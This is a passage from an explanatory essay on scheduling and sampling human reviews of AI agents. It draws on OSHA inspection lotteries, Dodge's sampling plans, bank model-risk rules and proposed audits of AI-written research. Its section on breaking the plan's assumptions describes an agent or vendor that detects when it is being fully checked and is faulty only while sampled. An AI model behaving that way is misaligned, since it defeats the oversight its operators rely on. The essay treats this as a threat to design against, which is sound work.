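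The comparison leaves out one possible benefit of random inspections, which is that the regulator could use what it finds to make better choices about which plants to inspect next. In the model, the regulator doesn't do this, so the comparison counts only the pollution that random inspections prevent.

### Lotteries among dangerous workplaces

Random inspections did more good in California, where the state's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in hazardous industries to inspect between 1996 and 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had not been chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). The researchers found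 no sign of harm to jobs, sales or the firms' survival.

Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, explained why the lottery mattered. Inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident, and injuries usually fall after a bad spell whether or not anyone visits. A regulator that looked only at such inspections would credit them with improvements that would have happened anyway. The team used workers' compensation claims rather than the injury logs that employers keep for the safety agency, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller records, which can look like a rise in injuries.

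The US Department of Labor, in a review, rates the causal evidence from the lottery as moderate because the researchers did not have the list the agency drew the workplaces from and had to find matching firms themselves.

From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ranked workplaces each year by their reported injury rates. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest rates on a primary list and about 7,000 on a secondary list. If a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could inspect, and software selected that many at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) uses the lists from 2001 to 2010. Its sample has 6,977 cases in which the software assigned a workplace to inspection and 9,164 in which it did not.

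Each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. Assignment alone reduced injuries by about 3.5%. Johnson and colleagues explain in the online appendix that this effect is smaller because offices did not inspect every workplace they were assigned, and later inspected some they were not assigned. The 9% estimate corrects for this.

The researchers then used machine learning to predict which workplaces would have the most injuries and which would improve most after an inspection. OSHA's own ranking relied on injury rates from two years earlier. With the same number of inspections, OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries, or up to 16,000 more over the decade, by inspecting the workplaces with the largest predicted improvement. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. A model trained only on the lists up to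 2006 gave similar benefits on the later ones, so the result doesn't depend on information OSHA could not have had at the time.

An agent's operator needs to predict how much harm a review would prevent, which can differ from how risky an action looks. An irreversible payment, for example, may get a high risk score even though reviewing it afterwards won't recover the money.

### What targeting alone can't find out

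OSHA used injury rates to decide which workplaces went on a list, then chose among them by lottery. Without the lottery, Johnson and colleagues could not have measured so convincingly what an inspection achieves or which workplaces respond best, so the case for better targeting depends on random selection. But the lottery covered only dangerous workplaces. Those on the primary list reported 12.8 injuries of the relevant kind per 100 full-time workers, compared with 2.3 across all private employers. The results are therefore a poor guide to what inspectors would find at a workplace with a low rate.

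According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, choosing workplaces by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that follow the rules. It also misses dangerous firms that report inaccurately or whose hazards have not yet seriously hurt anyone. Johnson and colleagues are less worried about false reports, since OSHA's earlier audits of a random sample of injury survey reports found few. Each year OSHA also added some workplaces with very low reported rates to its inspection list, to check their data.

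An agent's operator needs such checks even more. OSHA's surveys included workplaces it hadn't inspected, so it could learn about injuries there too. The operator of a refund agent often learns that a case was faulty only when someone reads it. If she reads only the cases with high risk scores, she won't know how many of the others are faulty.

The score can then go wrong and stay wrong. Suppose the shop has two kinds of refund, for broken goods and for late parcels, and the agent mishandles 5% of each. In the first week, the employee reviews twenty of each kind. There is a 46% chance that she finds at least one fault in one kind and none in the other. If she finds none in the late-parcel refunds, a score trained on her findings sends all forty of the next week's reviews to broken goods, where she keeps finding faults, which seems to confirm the score. Nobody reviews another late-parcel refund,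 so the score would not change even if the agent began to mishandle 20% of them. If four of the forty reviews were random and half of those fell on late-parcel refunds, she would find one of these faults in less than three weeks on average.

People can also exploit a score. If customers learn that the shop never reads claims below $30, those who send fake photographs will ask for $29.

The OSHA data seem to count against this worry, but employers had little way to know their risk of inspection. Workplaces just above the cutoff for a list were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. Among workplaces that the lottery passed over, those just above the cutoff had no fewer injuries afterwards, so the threat alone did not seem to make them safer. But OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on a list until an inspector arrived, and the cutoffs usually changed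 from year to year. Nursing homes, which could roughly predict their inspections, did respond. An operator should therefore keep the scoring rule secret where possible, though a rule that many people can test by trial and error will probably not stay secret.

### Ninety reviews by score and ten by lot

Suppose an agent's log has 10,000 actions and a reviewer has time to read 100. She reads the 90 with the highest risk scores and 10 drawn at random from the other 9,910. The log contains 50 faults, though she doesn't know this. The risk score is fairly good, so 18 of the faults are in the top 90 and 32 are in the rest. For simplicity, assume she recognises every fault she reads.

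She finds 18 faults in the 90 targeted reviews, or one in every five. Random reviews of the other actions turn up one in about 310, so targeting finds about 60 times as many faults per review. Targeting also gives her real examples to learn from, and she knows the exact fault rate among the top 90 because she has read them all.

But she cannot estimate the total number of faults from those 18, because she would have found the same 18 whether the rest of the log contained none or a thousand.

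The ten random reviews give only very weak evidence about the rest of the log. There is a 97% chance that all ten are clean, but that wouldn't show that the rest is clean too. Even if 26% of the remaining actions were faulty, or about 2,600 of them, ten random reviews would still all be clean 5% of the time. Ten reviews can rule out a very high fault rate, such as half of all actions, but they can't distinguish a rate of 0.3% from zero or from 3%.

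Finding a fault among the ten random cases doesn't help much either. Each of those cases stands for 991 unread ones, so a single fault would lead her to estimate 18 + 991, or 1,009, faults in the log. If she found none, she would estimate 18. The true number is 50. The high estimate comes up about 3% of the time, so her method is right on average, but its estimate on any one day is badly wrong.

The random results become useful as they accumulate. If a reviewer checks ten random cases a day for thirty days and finds no faults in the 300 cases, a fault rate above 1% is unlikely, provided that neither the agent nor the score changed during that time. Auditors of AI-written research also have to work out how many cases to check for a given chance of finding a fault.

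Ten draws are much better at catching someone who cheats often than someone who cheats once. If a vendor secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of the actions, a reviewer who could tell the difference would have a 65% chance of catching at least one case each day. A customer with one fake photograph would face only a one in 991 risk of being caught. By the formula for the inspection game, the penalty would have to be 990 times the gain to deter him.

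The reviewer should not know which ten are random. In the study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare, and a separate pile of random cases would contain almost no faults. If the ten are mixed in with the others, nearly one case in five is faulty, and she has a reason to read each one closely. Similarly, the officials who decided on penalties in the Gujarat experiment did not know whether a report came from a plant with extra inspections.

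### Dividing the budget

Reviewers who choose a small share of actions at random miss few faults they would otherwise have found, because the random reviews replace the targeted reviews that find the fewest. Suppose that in the same log the 50 actions with the highest scores contain 13 faults, the next 20 contain 3, the next 20 contain 2, and the next 10 contain 1.

| Targeted reviews | Random reviews | Faults found, on average | Fault rate in the rest that clean random reviews could still hide |
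|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 19 | Any |
| 90 | 10 | 18 | 26% |
| 70 | 30 | 16 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 50 | 13 | 5.8% |
| 0 | 100 | 0.5 | 3.0% |

Replacing the first ten targeted reviews with random ones catches one fewer fault, and replacing the first thirty catches three fewer. Replacing the last fifty would catch about thirteen fewer, and the limit in the last column would improve only from 5.8% to 3%. With these numbers, a random share of 10% to 30% looks sensible, and a share above half would be hard to justify unless the score were nearly useless.

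In simulations by Duflo and colleagues, a regulator that could observe little about pollution did best by concentrating its inspections heavily on the plants that looked dirtiest. With better information, it spread inspections more widely to reach plants that could clean up cheaply. Poor information alone is therefore not a reason to spread reviews evenly. But the simulated regulator was only trying to reduce pollution, and it knew how good its information was. An operator with a new risk score needs random reviews to find out how good the score is.

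The share of reviews chosen at random should therefore change over time. An operator could start at 30% when a risk score is new and cut this to 10% once a few hundred random reviews have found few faults. She should return to 30% after a model update or an edit to the agent's instructions, because the score was based on the earlier version. The same applies to the classifiers that check coding agents' commands, since a classifier is a risk score with a cutoff.

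She can also get more from the random reviews by drawing more heavily from the actions just below the cutoff. If the score is useful, many of the faults it misses will be there. Suppose 20 of the 32 missed faults are among the 910 actions ranked from 91 to 1,000. Drawing five cases from this band and five from the 9,000 actions below it raises her chance of finding at least one fault from 3% to 11%. When she estimates the total, she then counts each fault found in the band as 182 faults and each one found below it as 1,800. Every action still needs some chance of selection, however low its score, because her estimate would miss any faults in a group that is never sampled.

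## How much work to sample: audits of AI-written research

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) work out how many cases a reviewer should draw at random in a new kind of review at the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and a researcher may approve the output of hundreds of agent runs without knowing how it works. In a comprehension audit, the people who directed the work would have to explain it to an independent auditor. If they couldn't, the work would stop until they could.

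The audits are only a proposal, published in October 2026, and there are no trial results.

### From selection to pause

The auditors would work inside the company for months, with access to its code, plans and records. They would audit the work in units called "contributions", such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how a model is trained. Whoever directed a contribution and accepted the results would be responsible for all of it, however much of the work AI did.

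Auditors would have a fixed number of audits and wide freedom in choosing what to audit. They could pick a contribution at random, because it is important or new, or because a warning sign, such as a drop in review comments, suggests that nobody read it closely. Bodkin and colleagues want some of the audits to be random, or spread across departments, so that the company can track the failure rate over time. Auditors could not drop a contribution picked at random, but they could drop any other after reading the records if they explained why in writing.

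The auditors would prepare before telling the team about the audit, so the team would have too little time to study for it. The meeting would last perhaps ninety minutes and resemble an oral exam. Staff could use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. For each important aspect of the work, at least one person would need to thoroughly understand the design, the code and the decisions behind them, and know the results well. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers across the field understand little about that.

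A fictional example in the paper shows how a team could fail an audit. The team's software tries many ways of training a model and automatically passes the best version to other teams. The team explains the design well, but when the auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early, the team's leader says the software leaves it out. The code actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether that has happened, and the team fails even though a colleague had reviewed every code change.

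In a second example, an engineer passes the audit despite a flawed analysis of a strange test result, because the engineer knows what was done and sees the flaw when questioned. The audit tests understanding, so a company would still need other reviews to find mistakes in work that its staff understand.

The possible grades are a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, and a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause the contribution and any release that depends on it, including releases for internal use, until the team showed that it understood the work. Postponing the meeting past its deadline would lead to the same pause. Teams could appeal, but the pause would stay in force during the appeal. A department that failed repeatedly would lose permission to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. The company could not punish individuals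 for a failed audit.

### Less comment on longer code

Part of the case for these audits comes from public data. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 open-source code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. In these projects, programmers submit each change as a "pull request", which others can review before the project accepts it.

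In early 2024, human reviewers wrote about 4.0 comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, they wrote 1.8 on changes with no detectable AI use and 1.4 on changes with detectable AI use. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell much less. It stayed near 80% for changes without detectable AI use and was about 70% for changes with it, but this gap disappears if projects are weighted by their number of contributors. The share reviewed fell most for 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, from about 50% to 20%, though it fell only to around 40% in projects that were active throughout the period. These accounts' share of accepted changes tripled to 15%.

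The fall in the comment rate exaggerates the loss of attention, because changes also got longer. The study's monthly counts imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. Changes with detected AI use also got 1.1 comments. Reviewers therefore left about a quarter fewer comments on each change, although the comment rate fell by about half.

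Even this smaller drop could have other causes, such as cleaner code or automated reviewers that find simple mistakes first. Many AI tools also leave no trace, so some changes in the "no AI" group were surely AI-written. The data show that human comments haven't kept up with the amount of code, but they don't measure how well anyone understood it.

### Objections to the proposal

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, without any binding pauses. They concede that if the pilot found no gaps in understanding, the company could not tell whether its staff understood everything or the auditors couldn't spot ignorance. To test the auditors, the company could have a few volunteers present work they knew only from an AI-written summary, and count how many of them the auditors failed.

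The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of staff time. A large company could spare the hours, but few people have the expertise to be auditors. Those who do may depend on the company for income or access, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues would ideally have the law require external audits and bar companies from choosing their own auditors. Without such a law, a company racing its rivals could weaken the audits as soon as a failure threatened an important release.

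A more basic objection is that human understanding may not be the best protection. In Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, an automated classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has shown AI review of AI research to be adequate, so people should have to understand the work until somebody does. That is a reasonable default for systems that could help build their own successors. But a team that passes its audit may not catch more faults than one that fails, and only a trial could measure the difference.

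The audits have one advantage over reviews of an agent, because researchers may work more carefully if they expect to be questioned. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. As with nursing home inspections, the prospect of an audit could improve even work that no auditor examines.

### How many audits find a failure

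Suppose a share p of all contributions would fail an audit. One random audit misses the problem with probability 1 − p, and n independent audits all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 25% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a modest 17 audits per quarter to detect a widespread loss of understanding, and would rely on warning signs to find rarer failures.

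The formula assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If their catch rate is c, an audit finds a failure with probability p × c, which replaces p in the formula. The table shows how many audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

| Share that would fail | Auditors catch every failure | Auditors catch 80% | Auditors catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17 | 21 | 35 |
| 10% | 44 | 56 | 90 |
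| 5% | 90 | 113 | 182 |
| 1% | 459 | 574 | 919 |

Veterinary authorities make this correction when they test whether a country is free of a cattle disease. In *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV*, the target is a 95% chance of detecting the disease if it is present in 3.5% of herds. With a perfect test, they would need to sample 85 herds. The planners assumed a test that detects 80% of infections, which raised the number to 106. An early field study had put the test's detection rate at only 59%, and at that rate sampling 106 herds would give an 89% chance of detecting the disease.

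More audits make up for a low catch rate only if every failure has some chance of being caught. Auditors who know a lot about software and little about statistics might catch every software failure and no statistical ones. Their overall catch rate could still be 50%, but no number of audits would reveal the statistical failures.

### Failures that cluster

The formula also assumes that one audit's result tells nothing about the next. That is unlikely when the same team did both pieces of work, or when an agent handled two cases under the same faulty instructions. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives a standard correction, the design effect:

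D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ.

Here b is the number of items sampled from each group, and ρ measures how alike items in the same group are, from 0 (no more alike than items from different groups) to 1 (identical). Dividing the sample size by D gives the number of independent items that would estimate the failure rate equally well.

Suppose auditors choose nine teams at random and audit ten contributions from each. If the correlation between results from the same team (ρ) is 0.2, the design effect (D) is 2.8, and the 90 audits are worth about 32 independent ones. In the extreme case, 5% of teams understand none of their work and the rest understand all of it. The 90 audits are then worth only nine independent ones, and the chance of finding a failure is 37%, compared with 99% if the auditors checked one contribution from each of 90 teams.

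A reviewer of an agent should likewise read a few actions from many sessions, customers and types of task, instead of many actions from one session. But this sample may miss faults that only show across a whole session, so she also needs to read some sessions in full.

### What clean reviews prove

No sample can prove that there are no faults. Veterinarians who want to show that livestock are free of a disease choose a low infection rate and work out how likely an all-clear would be if the true rate were at least that high, according to a review by Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024). If an all-clear would be very unlikely and they get one, they can conclude that the true rate is probably lower.

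If n random audits find no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If auditors catch only a fraction c of failures, the limit is about 3/(n × c). These approximations are slightly too high for small samples. Calculated exactly, 17 audits that find no failures rule out a failure rate above 16% at the same confidence level, or above 32% if auditors catch only half of the failures. With 90 such audits, the limits fall to 3.3% and 6.5%.

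A company's confidence should also depend on what it believed before the audits. Suppose its leaders think it equally likely that a quarter of contributions would fail and that none would. After 17 clean audits by perfect auditors, the chance that a quarter would fail drops from 50% to 0.7%. If the auditors catch only half of failures, it drops to 9%.

A single failure is a good reason to audit more work, but it doesn't show that a quarter of the company's research is beyond its staff's understanding. Similarly, *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* notes that one positive result doesn't show that a disease has passed the chosen threshold. Even if only 5% of contributions would fail, 17 audits by perfect auditors would find at least one failure 58% of the time.

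### Dodge's plan for earning less review

An operator who has reviewed an agent many times without finding a fault will want to review it less. Factories faced the same choice long before AI. In 1943 Harold Dodge, a founder of statistical quality control, published a plan for inspecting items as they come off a production line. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes it in two steps:

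1. Check every item until i in a row are free of faults.
2. Then check only a random fraction f. As soon as a fault turns up, go back to checking every item.

The share of items checked depends on how long each step lasts. If a share p of items is faulty, full checking lasts on average (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p × (1 − p)^i) items, and sampling lasts 1/(f × p). The long-run share checked works out as

f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i).

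Suppose an operator checks an agent's actions under this plan, with f at 5% and i at 50, and corrects every fault she finds.

| Fault rate | Average length of full checking | Share of actions checked | Share of all actions that are faulty and get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51 actions | 5% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 65 actions | 8% | 0.92% |
| 5% | 240 actions | 41% | 2.97% |
| 10% | 1,930 actions | 91% | 0.89% |

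The plan adjusts to the fault rate, so nobody has to know it in advance. The reviewer soon checks only a little of a good agent's work but continues to check nearly all of a bad agent's. The share of faulty actions that get through peaks at 3%, when the fault rate is about 5%. At higher fault rates, the reviewer checks so much that fewer faults get through.

Later plans reduce checking in several steps. An operator could check every action, then one in five, then one in 25, moving to the next step after 50 clean checks. In the original version, a reviewer who finds a fault goes back one step, while in a stricter version she returns to full checking. The stricter version seems better for agents, because one fault may be the first sign that the model has changed. The lightest step still needs caution, because the 100 clean checks needed to reach it are consistent with a fault rate of up to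 3%.

### Where agents break the plan's assumptions

Dodge assumed that the production process was "in statistical control". *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* defines this as every item having the same chance of a fault, independently of the other items. It isn't safe to assume that either condition holds for an agent's work.

A new model version breaks the first assumption most severely, because the clean record came from a model that is no longer in use. If the operator keeps checking 5% of actions after an update, an average of 19 faulty actions get through before she catches one, which may be far too many if the actions are irreversible. The average is the same whether the new version fails once in ten actions or once in a thousand, because each faulty action has a one-in-twenty chance of being checked.

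The operator should therefore return to full checking when the model, instructions or tools change, without waiting for a fault. For manufactured goods, the American military standard *MIL-STD-1916* requires inspectors to resume full checking if the items' configuration changes, if conditions are no longer stable, or if production stops for more than three working days. After finding a critical fault, they must also inspect everything made since the last good item they checked. An agent's operator can use a log to recheck earlier work in the same way, though it may be too late to reverse what she finds. If a vendor changes the model without telling anyone, only an automated test for such changes can trigger full checking.

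*MIL-STD-1916* also requires enough staff to return to full inspection before it allows sampling. The refund shop doesn't have enough staff, since its employee can read only 40 of the agent's 2,000 weekly cases. The shop could give a new version 40 cases a week, hold each one for the employee's approval, and leave the rest to the old version if the vendor still offers it. Reaching 50 clean cases in a row would then take at least nine days.

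The operator should also keep a separate count of clean cases for each kind of task, because good results on one kind are little evidence of how the agent will do on another. An agent that has paid fifty small refunds correctly hasn't shown that it can handle a $500 claim for a damaged sofa.

The plan also depends on the reviewer's catch rate. Suppose 10% of actions are faulty and she notices half of the faults she sees. The agent's fault rate then looks like 5% to her, so she checks 41% of its actions instead of 91%. She also misses half of the faults in the actions she checks. As a result, 8% of all actions are faulty and get through, nine times as many as with a perfect reviewer. Fatigue makes this worse, because long stretches of full checking tire her, and the more faults she misses, the sooner she can stop full checking under the plan.

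An agent or vendor that can tell which step the reviewer is on could exploit the plan. In the worst case, every action is correct during full checking and faulty during sampling. Full checking then lasts 50 actions. Sampling lasts 20 on average, and 19 faults get through before the reviewer finds one. In the long run, 19 of every 70 actions, or 27%, are faulty and get through. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan still guarantees a limit when the process isn't stable, but this limit is nine times the 3% for a stable process.

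According to Hryniewicz, critics call this worst case unrealistic, and one of them showed that only an all-knowing "evil demon" could produce it. An agent that makes honest mistakes is also unlikely to produce it. But an agent that has to wait for approval before every action gets an obvious sign that all its actions are being checked. If the actions are reversible, the reviewer can avoid giving this sign by checking them afterwards in the log.

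Sometimes an agent never qualifies for less than full checking. An agent with a 10% fault rate would need nearly 2,000 checks on average to reach 50 clean actions in a row. When manufactured goods stay under full inspection for a long time, *MIL-STD-1916* lets the government stop accepting them until the maker removes the cause of the defects. Likewise, an operator should withdraw such an agent and have it fixed rather than pay a reviewer to correct its work indefinitely.

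### Counting actions as well as days

An agent that does ten times the work under the same monthly review has ten times as many unreviewed actions. If a fault affects 5% of actions and starts just after a review, it spoils about 50 actions before the next review when the agent takes 1,000 actions a month, and about 500 when it takes 10,000. This increase is easy to overlook because the review schedule hasn't changed.

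A reviewer who catches every fault they read, and who reads 90 actions chosen at random, has a 99% chance of finding at least one fault when 5% of actions are faulty, whether the log contains 1,000 actions or 10,000. But an operator usually cares about the number of faults as well as the rate. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten faults in a log, the reviewer has to read about 26% of it, which is about 260 actions out of 1,000 or 2,600 out of 10,000.

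How much shorter the interval should be depends on how faults arise. In the earlier cost example, the best interval between reviews was 3.2 days. Suppose the agent does ten times the work but faults still start once in 100 days, as they might if most came from vendor updates. Each fault then costs ten times as much a day, and the best interval falls to one day. If each action can introduce a fault, such as a bad entry in the agent's memory, faults also start ten times as often, and the best interval falls to about eight hours. The agent then takes the same number of actions between reviews as it did before.

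An operator who wants to limit the worst case, as nuclear inspectors do, has to review the agent ten times as often either way, because it can reach the threshold for serious harm ten times as fast.

Greater autonomy has a similar effect even if the agent does no more work. A programmer who answers an agent's questions all day notices some of its mistakes without a formal review. In auto mode, she deals with the agent far less often and has fewer chances to notice them, so scheduled reviews have to make up for this. The same is true in AI research, where output may also be growing. The median regular contributor in the open-source data submitted 2.8 times as much code in mid-2026 as in early 2024. If a company's research output grew that much while it kept to 17 audits a quarter, it would be just as likely to detect a 25% failure rate, but nearly three times as much work would go unaudited.

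The number of days since the last review still matters, because models, customers and laws change while an agent is idle. The military standard's rule about production breaks has a similar purpose. An operator can limit both days and actions, and hold a review when the agent reaches either limit. She should count the actions that can do harm. An agent that reads ten times as many files but pays the same number of refunds doesn't need ten times as many reviews. One that pays larger refunds may need more, so for a refund agent the total amount paid may be a better measure than the number of actions.

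The refund shop might hold a review after every 2,000 cases or two weeks, whichever comes first. In an ordinary week, this is the Friday review it already has. If the agent handled 20,000 cases in a holiday week, the shop would need ten reviews of forty cases each, but the employee has time for only one. The shop would have to hire more reviewers before the holidays or limit how many cases the agent could complete without a person.

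## A calendar plus a list of changes: bank models and audits of AI developers

A limit on days or actions triggers a review whether or not the agent has changed. From 2011 to 2026, American bank regulators expected banks to review every statistical model at least once a year, and to check it again whenever they changed it significantly.

### Yearly reviews and material changes

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, value investments and estimate how much they could lose in a crisis. In 2011 two regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), jointly advised banks on models that are wrong or that staff misuse. In its covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve asks for a review of each model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted".

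OCC (2011) distinguishes this yearly review from validation, a thorough check of a model's design, data and results by people who generally neither built it nor use it. In the yearly review, the bank determines whether the model works as intended and whether the existing checks are enough, and it may just confirm the last validation. Banks should also validate any material change to a model before using it. The regulators considered it good practice to repeat the full validation of every model at a fixed interval, but they didn't specify the interval or give a numerical test for what counts as material.

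The scheme is easy to enforce because it depends on records. Only approved people should be able to alter a model's code, and the bank should log every change. An inventory of all models gives the dates of past and planned validations and how long the bank expects each model to remain valid. Internal auditors check that the inventory is complete and that validations happen on time.

The regulators also listed warning signs. If staff often override a model, it probably needs revision. A complete absence of overrides is also suspicious, so an unusually high or low rate is worth investigating. Complaints are a less reliable trigger, because users are less likely to challenge results that benefit them. If the refund agent wrongly refused valid claims, for example, the shop's finance team might see only that refunds were down.

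### What the regulators dropped in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) drops both the yearly review and the separate instruction to validate material changes. The timing of validation now depends on the model's purpose and method, the limits of the data, and how often and how much the model changes. If a bank considers a model immaterial, the bank may only need to list it and watch for signs that the model has become important.

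The regulators describe the new guidance as unenforceable and say they won't criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the old guidance had led banks to spend heavily on periodic validation, and the industry complained that it had become more prescriptive than intended, especially for small banks. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate models every year, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

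A single interval for all models will be too long for those that drift fast or too short for those that barely change, which is a good reason to drop it. But a bank that sets its own interval can choose a convenient one, and an examiner no longer has a fixed date to check it against.

The revision excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Rapid change makes detailed guidance hard to write, but it also makes old reviews less reliable, so banks could use advice on when to review these systems. Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm, notes that banks' general duties to manage risk still cover the excluded tools.

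In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, using the federal government's new term for AI, "super intelligence". OCC (2026) suggests classifying an agent by the possible consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. A simple rule-following agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with drafting. But the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Banks still largely decide for themselves how often to review an agent.

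### Internal audits at AI developers

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more varied calendar for the companies that build the most advanced models. Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board. Their audits would test whether the company's safety controls work, while the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose test what researchers understand.

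Across industries, auditors typically examine high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three. Gomez and colleagues would adjust these intervals based on how quickly each kind of finding goes out of date.

| What the auditors examine | Suggested frequency |
|---|---|
| Governance, such as who can approve a release, and stable technical systems | Every year |
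| The model's behaviour and the fastest-changing controls | Every three to six months, where the risk is high or after a serious event |
| Controls that software can test, such as access and logging | Continuously |
| An area hit by an unexpected event | An extra audit, taking six to eight weeks |

Software would do the continuous audits, but people would still have to follow up its findings and check the software itself. Events that call for an extra audit include a safety incident, strange behaviour by a model, a new way of getting around its safeguards, and a release without the required approvals. A sudden reorganisation could also justify one, because new teams may not follow the old procedures.

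Gomez and colleagues warn that audits can be too frequent. A formal audit often takes several weeks, and the audited team has to give interviews, find documents and report on its repairs. The resulting "assurance fatigue" affects the people under review rather than the reviewers. If each audit occupied a team for four weeks, yearly audits would take up 8% of its time and quarterly audits 31%. The same people often have to fix the problems, so frequent audits could leave them too little time for repairs.

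However, Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days. A developer with yearly audits would release about three models between audits. Even an extra audit of six to eight weeks could take half the time until the next release. The extra audit would protect users of the current model only if the developer restricted that model, or delayed its release, while the auditors worked.

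The proposal draws on professional standards and the experience of other industries. Its intervals don't come from measurements of how fast controls at AI developers fail, so they are best treated as a starting point.

### What the law requires

Legislators have also begun to set schedules and deadlines, mainly for companies that train the largest "frontier" models. California's law is the only one in the table whose listed duty already applied in early December 2026.

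| Law | Duty | Timing | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audit | Every year from 2028 | Large frontier developers |
| New York RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers |
| California SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, since January 2026 | Frontier developers |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Monitor systems after sale | Throughout a system's life, once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI systems |

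California shortens its reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its law also combines scheduled reviews with requirements triggered by changes, much as the 2011 bank guidance did. Large developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year, and a developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model.

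The incident deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so they limit how long it can wait to report the incident but don't shorten the detection delay. California also defines a critical incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model, for instance, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the deletion of PocketOS's database would not have qualified.

None of the three state laws specifies when a shop must review its refund agent, because their duties concern the developer and its models. Article 72 applies to particular AI systems, so it could cover a single deployed agent if the agent's use is high-risk. The EU classes the assessment of job applicants as high-risk, which would include an interviewing agent such as Zara if a company used it in the EU. The provider would have to collect and analyse data on the agent's performance throughout its life. Article 26 also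 requires an organisation that uses such a system to monitor it and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These rules probably wouldn't cover an ordinary refund agent, and Article 72 sets no interval for human review even for high-risk systems.

### How to write a change trigger

Most operators will therefore have to write their own list of changes. A useful trigger specifies an event that a program can detect, what the reviewer must examine, the person responsible, and whether the agent may continue in the meantime.

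"Review the agent after any major change to its instructions" is a poor trigger because the person making the edit decides whether it is major. The colleague who shortened the refund agent's instructions would probably have called the edit minor. Instead, a program can compare the current text with the last reviewed version and report any difference.

The shop's list might look like this:

| Change | Event that starts the review | What the shop does |
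|---|---|---|
| New model version | The version name changes, or an automated test detects a shift in the model's answers | Hold the new version's first forty cases for approval |
| New tool or permission | Someone adds or removes a tool, or raises a limit | Approve the change before it takes effect, and recalculate the time to serious harm |
| Changed instructions | The text differs from the last reviewed version | Run stored test cases, then read all the steps of twenty live ones |
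| New user group | The first case arrives from a new country, language or sales channel | Sample that group separately for a month |
| Incident | The agent pays or writes to the wrong customer, or someone stops it just in time | Suspend the action involved, review within a day, and recheck earlier cases |

Removing a tool belongs on the list because an agent that can no longer check eligibility may carry on without checking. Near misses also belong on it because the cause is the same whether or not somebody intervened.

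A review of one change should not normally move the date of the next regular review. If the employee has checked only how the agent handles customers in a new country, she has learned little about the rest of its work.

### Agreeing in advance which changes need no new review

A strict list can produce too many reviews. If the shop edits its agent's instructions every week, those edits alone will trigger 52 reviews a year, most of them for harmless changes. Staff may then avoid useful improvements or make changes without logging them.

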